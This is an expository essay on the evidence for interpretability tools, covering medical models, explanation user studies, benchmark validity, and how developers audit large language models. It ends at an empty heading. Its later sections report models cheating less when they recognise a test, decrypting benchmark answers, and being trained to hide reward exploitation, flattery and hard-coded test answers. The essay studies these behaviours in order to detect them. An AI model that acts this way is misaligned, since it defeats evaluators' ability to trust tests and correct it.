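Here the right-hand side is 80/70, so doctors would have to act on the interpretable model's correct alerts at least 14% more often. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which doctors might also act on because the model's reasons sound sensible.

Hatherley and colleagues don't measure any of these quantities. They conclude that less accurate models "may" produce better results under some conditions, and that it will often be unclear in advance which model would help more. They also point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had improved patients' health. This is a fair objection to automatically preferring accuracy, but it applies equally to interpretable systems, since a doctor who understands a model may still treat patients no better.

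Hatherley and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to London's than the exchange over "lethal prejudice" suggests. London asks for concrete assurance that a simpler model brings some offsetting benefit, and a trial showing that doctors used it better would provide that. Hatherley and colleagues could hardly object to a black box that saved more lives in the same trial. The two sides disagree about what a hospital should do before such a trial. London would have it choose the more accurate model unless someone proves a benefit from the simpler one, while Hatherley and colleagues would favor neither by default.

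Hospitals often use sepsis models without knowing whether greater accuracy saves lives. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so we can't tell from it whether the higher AUC has saved anyone, even though 731 hospitals use the model. A trial could assign some wards to the boosted trees and others to a published scorecard, with the same rules for responding to alerts, and compare how many patients with sepsis survived. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital can at least test both models on its own recent patients, counting only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, and see how many cases the scorecard would miss.

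## Whether explanation tools help people find errors

Inside firms, post-hoc explanation tools are mostly used by engineers trying to work out what is wrong with a model, such as a hospital's sepsis model that misses cases. Studies since 2016 have found that whether the tools help depends heavily on the task. People have used explanations to remove meaningless words from a text classifier and to confirm faults they already suspected. They have done much worse at discovering faults nobody had mentioned to them and at judging whether a single prediction is right.

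### What LIME and Shapley values compute

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. For a photograph, the software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and runs the black box on each altered copy. It then looks for a weighted sum g of the remaining patches that comes close to the black box's output f:

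$$\min_g\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2.$$

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The practitioner limits g to a few patches, perhaps ten, so that a person can understand it. The patches with the largest weights in g are the explanation. For text, the software removes words instead of patches.

Explanations that highlight patches of an image can't express some rules. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No patch can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere in the picture.

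Shapley values, which split a loan applicant's risk between debt and income, are averages that can hide how two inputs work together. Suppose a model's output is 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it is added before B and 0.6 if it is added after, for an average of 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it is added before A and 0.4 if it is added after, for an average of 0.25.

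A different model could start at 0.2 and add 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, and its Shapley values for this case would be the same. But if B is missing from the next case, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.65. A practitioner who sees only the two Shapley values can't tell which model she has.

The values also don't show whether the model's rule is sound. If A is a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion and B is the lesion's outline, then 0.45 correctly reflects the ruler's larger contribution. The calculation would be the same if A were the outline and B the ruler. To recognize the bad rule, a person has to know that a ruler isn't a sign of cancer, and judging a rule from LIME's weights takes the same kind of outside knowledge.

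### Explanations that disagree

The four outputs above also show how two correct calculations can give different answers. If LIME counts all four combinations equally, it gives A a weight of 0.45 and B a weight of 0.25, the same as the Shapley values. If it ignores the combination with both features missing, because that one is least like the original, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. The 0.60 is how far the output falls when only A is missing, while the 0.45 averages the falls from removing A with B present and with B missing. A has the larger weight either way here, but with 20 inputs the ranking can also change.

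LIME's users must choose how close an altered case has to be to the original to count. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that nobody has said what aspect of the explanation this setting should control. They cite Krishna and colleagues (2022) on explanation methods that contradict one another, which leaves practitioners unsure which to believe.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check, which is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be describing what the original network learned. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports that several heatmap methods have failed checks of this sort.

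Passing the check proves less than failing it, because a map that changes may still be wrong. Other researchers test faithfulness by altering the highlighted pixels or retraining the model without them. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a supplier who calls an explanation faithful should say which test it passed.

### Bad reasons that anyone can recognise

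The best results for explanation tools come from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism newsgroup.

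The researchers removed many of the unhelpful words by hand and made a second classifier. To see which classifier would work elsewhere, they collected 1,638 web pages on the same two subjects.

| | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who relied on the test score would have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them six posts, each with up to six words highlighted as an explanation. Most picked the cleaned classifier, though they had no training in machine learning and never saw the web pages.

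Other workers on the site repaired the original classifier by marking words it should not use. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems, so the explanations seem to have helped. But the task was unusually well suited to explanations, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and deleting a word is a simple repair. Few people could judge the relevance of a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen as easily.

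The same paper contains the best-known demonstration of an explanation exposing a shortcut. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had mislabeled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then showed them the LIME explanations and asked again.

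| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Nearly half the students had worked out the role of the snow without help, from only ten pictures. Every student saw a bad model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a good one.

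### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had no reason to suspect a particular fault. Engineers checking a model before launch are usually in this position.

The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared only on training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For the comparison models without this fault, the figure was below 10%.

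Heatmaps highlighted a tag that the model was using, but they also highlighted tags the model ignored. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. So an engineer who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the model relies on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

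A method called TCAV gave fewer false alarms. The user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and the software measures how much the model's output depends on it. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but was less reliable for the blur. However, it can detect reliance on a tag only if the user thinks to test for one.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answers.

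| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are ineffective for shortcuts the user doesn't know about. This slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps and TCAV, since people without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower with either tool than with no explanation. But their median rating with either tool was 3, the middle of the scale, and a neutral review doesn't stop a faulty model.

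*Post hoc Explanations* compared explanations of faulty models with those of sound ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, offers a way to make that comparison for any type of explanation method. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A measurable difference between the two sets of explanations would mean that they contain information about the fault, but a person might not notice it, particularly an engineer with one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

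Software may have to do some of the noticing, as it did when Lapuschkin and colleagues found their network's blue-border shortcut.

### Judging a single prediction

A doctor or loan officer usually wants to know whether a particular prediction is right. Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge this, with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods for image classifiers. Two methods produced heatmaps, and two matched parts of the picture to typical examples from the training data, as the image networks Rudin favours do.

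The participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. In one version, they succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their judgments about which parts of pictures looked alike also differed from the example-matching networks' output, which supports Grote and Buchholz's doubts about calling such networks interpretable.

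These participants were not experts, and the researchers hid the class names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A radiologist who can read the scan herself might do better. Still, the result is fair evidence that the explanation alone does not reveal a mistake.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, which the bank surveys did not. Participants preferred the model with explanations unless the one without was about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. They were willing to give up that much accuracy even though the explanations had barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

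An interpretable model should avoid some of these problems, because people can see the rule it actually uses. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predicted prices, but some people also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

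In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of a two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, which is one measure of understanding. But when they priced ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though accepting its prices unchanged would have made their own more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price estimate far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. So being able to predict the model's output did not make people better at noticing when it was wrong.

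Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the weights again made no significant difference. A warning about unusual inputs helped people correct the model more than seeing the weights did, and such a warning can also be added to a black box.

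The weights had been very helpful to the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment on that basis. Reading the model helped specialists who were looking for its weak points before use, but it did not help people who were pricing one apartment after another. The study tested members of the public with one simple model, so doctors reading a risk score might behave differently.

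### Data scientists with and without the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six used an additive model and its charts, while five used boosted trees and SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values.

The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but they could have thought of that without a chart. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers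 gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

The participants were nonetheless confident that they understood the charts, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the names of the inputs, so that the least important appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated its readiness on the favourable side of the scale. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately than those who used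 SHAP. People with more machine learning experience were more reluctant to put the model into use.

Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it can't show whether they would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 119 practitioners and similar income data. One group got ordinary code and no ready-made explanations. The other four groups each got either static charts or an interactive tool, for either an additive model or boosted trees. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which change to a person's details would reverse the model's prediction.

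| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Charts, additive model | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| Charts, boosted trees with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive tool, additive model | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive tool, boosted trees with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

People with tools scored barely above the 40% expected from guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder, but these tools only took more effort to use.

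Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People quickly see a plausible answer in a chart and stop there. The group without ready-made charts had to read documentation and write code, so they understood more.

That group did have some access to explanations, because its members could click on hints that included charts, and some produced their own explanations with other software. The experiment therefore compared explanations people sought out or made themselves with explanations they were given, and those they sought out or made may well have been useful. It also tested how well people understood the model and data, not how well they found faults. With only about 25 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the four tool groups all scored within about three points of one another and well below the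 fifth group.

### What users report

These experiments gave people unfamiliar models and a short time to study them. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead asked 34 users of post-hoc methods about a recent project of their own. Twenty-four worked in universities and only six in industry. Respondents could choose more than one goal, and 18 had wanted to debug or improve a model. Slightly more wanted to understand patterns in data or to increase trust, and three mentioned compliance with regulations.

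Respondents had little guidance in choosing a method. Feature attribution, the family that includes LIME and Shapley values, was the most popular type, and its users named 16 different techniques. About half of the 34 respondents chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented, nearly as many chose it because it was popular, and ten cited rigorous research.

More worryingly, fifteen people (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and three were unsure. The most common check (44.1%) was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This can expose explanations that look strange to an expert, but a tool that always produced plausible explanations would pass even if they were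 false.

Even so, 15 people (44.1%) said the method had helped significantly, and 11 said it had helped moderately. Only one said it had not helped at all. So at least seven people found an explanation moderately or significantly helpful without knowing how to check it.

The respondents may have been right that explanations helped them. An engineer who follows a suspicious explanation to a data error, corrects it and sees the model improve has good evidence that the explanation helped, even if she never tested its faithfulness. But Moshkovitz and colleagues admit that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. They also cite the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which participants liked tools they misread, as a reason to doubt users' enthusiasm. The survey had 34 respondents, mostly academics, so it is weak evidence of how common such experiences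 are in banks or hospitals.

Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven said their method helped significantly, and two said it helped moderately. These ratings are better than those for the post-hoc methods, but the nine had chosen to build interpretable models, so they were probably inclined to rate them favorably.

Research papers supply little of the missing evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% contained a study with users. Yet 76% claimed to demonstrate a practical effect, such as better debugging. The language model recorded these claims without judging whether they were true. The researchers checked 25 of its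 answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The review also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define what an explanation is for, and to test it on that task, before inventing more methods. They consider the objection that deep learning's methods also came before its theory, which was Yann LeCun's answer to the charge of alchemy. They reply that deep learning had test scores to show which methods worked. Explanation research has no equivalent measure, so it may keep producing methods without getting better at explaining.

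### Which debugging tasks have evidence of benefit

The evidence for explanation tools is strongest when people use them to remove irrelevant words from a text classifier, because Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the improvement on data from another source. The evidence is also reasonably good for confirming a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. Heatmaps often mark things the model ignores, so the practitioner also needs to edit the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags, and see whether the model's answer changes.

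The evidence that explanation tools help people find errors in tabular data is mixed. Data scientists using the tools' charts caught some planted errors but missed most, and nobody has shown that they would have caught fewer by spending the same time on the raw records. Specialists have found such errors, as Caruana and colleagues did with the missing heart rates, but unsuccessful searches are seldom published.

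There is little evidence that explanations help ordinary users discover a model's shortcut when nobody has suggested it to them, and even less when the shortcut is diffuse, like a blurred background. Experiments on whether explanations help people spot a single wrong prediction have been discouraging. There is better evidence for forming a second opinion before seeing the model's output, or for alerts about unusual inputs.

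A firm can test its own reviewers instead of relying on these averages, using the method Adebayo and colleagues used. It trains one copy of a model on data with a planted shortcut and another on clean data, then gives both to the review team without saying which is which. If the team rejects the faulty copy and approves the sound one, and does so again with a different shortcut, the firm's explanation tools are probably worth having. If the team approves both, the firm should not count its use of those tools as a safeguard.

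## How developers judge large language models

A large language model answers almost any request in free text, and most requests have no single correct answer. Developers therefore can't rely on scoring its answers against known outcomes, as a hospital can when it checks a sepsis model against which patients turned out to have sepsis. Instead, they collect several kinds of evidence before release, mostly about what the model does. A smaller share comes from mechanistic interpretability, and researchers have begun to test whether it reveals faults that the other evidence would miss.

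### Four kinds of behavioural evidence

Developers usually announce a model with its test results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one model under two names with different safeguards. It begins with the model's improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and its achievements in pre-release testing, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Benchmark scores are easy to compare across models, but they cover only tasks that someone has chosen and can grade.

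Preference ratings cover open-ended requests. Raters see two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the better one. Leaderboards commonly turn the votes into a rating R for each model, so that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

If model A leads model B by 100 points, raters prefer A's answer 64% of the time. Errors that raters miss don't lower a model's rating, and flattery they enjoy raises it, a weakness that contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update.

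In a behavioural safety test, the developer gives the model a chance to do something wrong, such as cheat on a coding task, and counts how often it does. The count depends on which situations the testers thought of. It also means little if the model behaves differently outside the test.

User trials measure what people can achieve with a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the developer's report on its pre-release tests. Teams of experts used the model on a research task about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Both figures are based on people's guesses about working without the model, so a second group that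 worked without it would give a firmer answer.

### What a benchmark score measures

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. An answer is marked correct only if it exactly matches the stored answer. Whether a high score shows that a model can reason is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure.

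In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the papers for 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available.

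A benchmark score can mislead when the questions avoid what models find hard. The AIME, a mathematics exam for school students, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers, where Bean and colleagues say language models struggle.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 500-question test a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Comparing the models question by question can narrow the margin.

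The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it misses many benchmarks that developers use now, and it leaves out companies' private tests. When two experts judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately. These limits make the exact percentages less certain, but the gap between the claims made about benchmarks and what the benchmarks check is too wide for a few disputed judgements to explain.

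A developer can check validity by looking at how scores on different benchmarks move together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from a simple model in which each score reflects a hidden ability A plus an error specific to that benchmark:

$$\text{score}_j=\lambda_j A+e_j.$$

If the scores and the ability are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values. Two mathematics benchmarks with λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72, but that alone would not prove that they measure mathematics. If both also had a correlation of 0.7 with a history quiz, they might mostly reflect how large or well trained each model is. Good evidence requires that tests of the same ability correlate highly with each other and less with tests of other abilities.

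### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that the model responds to a test as it would to an ordinary request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish the two. Each model read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

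The AUC for ranking tests above real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. The strongest overall was Claude Opus 4.6. Several newer models have since overtaken it in general ability, so current models may score higher.

Part of such a score can come from a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia X-rays. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. A model that appears to recognise tests may therefore be partly recognising a writing style. The researchers recommend using real-use transcripts from the same family as the model under test, and offer a correction for collections that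 mix families.

They also asked the models directly, which gives something close to an upper limit on test recognition, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Still, test recognition has already disrupted evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits its developer's intentions). The model's written reasoning referred to being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of an alignment test.

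Capability scores can be misleading too. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where papers and blog posts sometimes reveal the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way shows skill, but it doesn't show that the model can find the fact by searching.

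The most direct evidence that a test label changes a model's behaviour comes from a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because they come from a few days' work. The comparison also used only one environment.

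A little arithmetic shows how much such a change could matter. If a model recognises a share q of tests, a behavioural test measures

$$q\,m_{\text{recognised}}+(1-q)\,m_{\text{unrecognised}},$$

where each m is the rate of bad behaviour in that condition. With rates of 7% and 34% and q = 0.8, the test would report 12.4%, although the rate in use would be 34%. The error can also go the other way. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave badly because it detects a simulation in which nothing has consequences.

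### Looking inside the network

Someone who suspects that a model behaves differently in tests can look for signs of this in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every piece of text.

The simplest tool is a probe. A researcher collects prompts from tests and from real use, runs the model on each, and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits weights w and a constant b to predict the label:

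$$p(\text{test})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Finally, she scores the probe on prompts it has not seen. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes of this kind separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even have picked up a feature that merely accompanies tests, such as tidier formatting.

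A probe also finds only what its user thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength. Training reduces the reconstruction error while forcing most strengths to zero, so each piece of text activates only a few features, perhaps 160 out of many thousands. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a short description of the feature. One feature in Anthropic's Mythos Preview, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature and is not evidence that the model feels anything.

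The next step is attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. Let y be the gap between the model's scores for answering "yes" and "no". To a first approximation, feature i contributes

$$f_i\times\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}.$$

If a feature has strength 3 and y rises by 0.4 for each extra unit of strength, the feature contributes about 1.2 to y. Circuit tracing repeats this calculation between layers to map how features affect one another. The estimate can be poor because the slope at strength 3 may not hold as the strength falls to zero.

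An intervention tests the estimate by setting the feature to zero and running the rest of the network again. If y falls by about 1.2, the result supports the attribution. If y hardly changes, the attribution may be wrong, or another part of the network may carry the same information. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, which is called steering. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or strengthening directions linked to test awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's because they show that the directions affect behaviour.

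### How reliable the descriptions of features are

A feature's description can be wrong even if the feature is real. Researchers usually check it by giving the description to another language model, which tries to predict where the feature will be active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether these scores stay the same when someone changes an arbitrary part of the procedure. They used the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

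$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the differences in score are mostly noise. For the method that predicts a feature's strength word by word, the value was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other when only the description's wording changed. It fell to about zero when the researchers drew a new random sample of example passages.

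For three of the four scoring methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the ten highest on another no more than would be expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so a developer who saw only the average would not notice the problem. This matters to anyone who picks a few well-described features to monitor. The study used small models, of 160 million and 8 billion parameters, and measured whether scores are consistent. It did not test whether the descriptions are true.

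Sparse autoencoders have also performed worse than simpler tools in practical use. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which described its attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Probes are well suited to detecting known kinds of harm because labelled examples are available. Autoencoders should have an advantage in finding problems that nobody has labelled, which is what auditing experiments test.

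### Searching for planted faults

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a fault into a model and see whether somebody else can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

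The result shows that access helps, but not which kind. A team that can search the training data may find the fault there without learning anything from the network's activations. Four teams are also too few to measure anything precisely.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed. The researchers trained 14 hidden behaviours into copies of an open model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the answers to software tests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, a version of Claude, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

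| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many prompts and return the answers in bulk, and they don't read activations. Without the second model, the same three methods did no better than ordinary conversation, mainly because the agent used them too little or badly.

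Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because it often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. On one version of the model with a hidden scepticism towards laws that regulate AI, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with conversation alone and in eight with autoencoder features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. On the model that hard-coded answers, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the fault.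 A better investigator might have understood the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to use more of what the tools reveal as the agents improve.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool helps someone predict what a model will do next, which is close to the definition of mechanistic understanding. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten facts each. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. One language model was given a trained model's decisions on ten cases and the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model then used that rule to predict the trained model's decisions on 90 new cases.

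Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a confident but false explanation, and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
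| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, two attribution methods, gradients and relevance patching, improved results by about three to five points over the ten cases alone. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each fact, and relevance patching refines this idea. Like Shapley values, both show which inputs mattered. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

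To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each method's scores separated the facts in the hidden rule from the others. Relevance patching and gradients did so with an AUC above 0.79. Autoencoder features scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. The scores from several of the weaker methods depended mostly on which fact was being scored (a car's colour, for example) and hardly at all on whether the rule used it.

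The experiment also gives a limit on what any internal tool can add. If the tool's output carries I units of information about the model's next decision, beyond what the examples and the explanation already provide, the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{I/2}.$$

With I = 0.02, the tool can add at most ten percentage points. If a conversation with the model already reveals everything relevant, the tool adds nothing, however accurate it is. Even an impressive demonstration of a tool therefore needs a comparison with the results of someone who only questioned the model.

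Every method failed on rules with four facts, with accuracies between 57% and 61%, and a real credit model might use dozens of inputs. But the investigator could not choose which cases to see, while a human auditor would pick informative ones. The small networks may also differ from frontier models, so the results are better evidence about the tools of 2026 than about what interpretability can eventually do.

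### Internal evidence in Anthropic's release decisions

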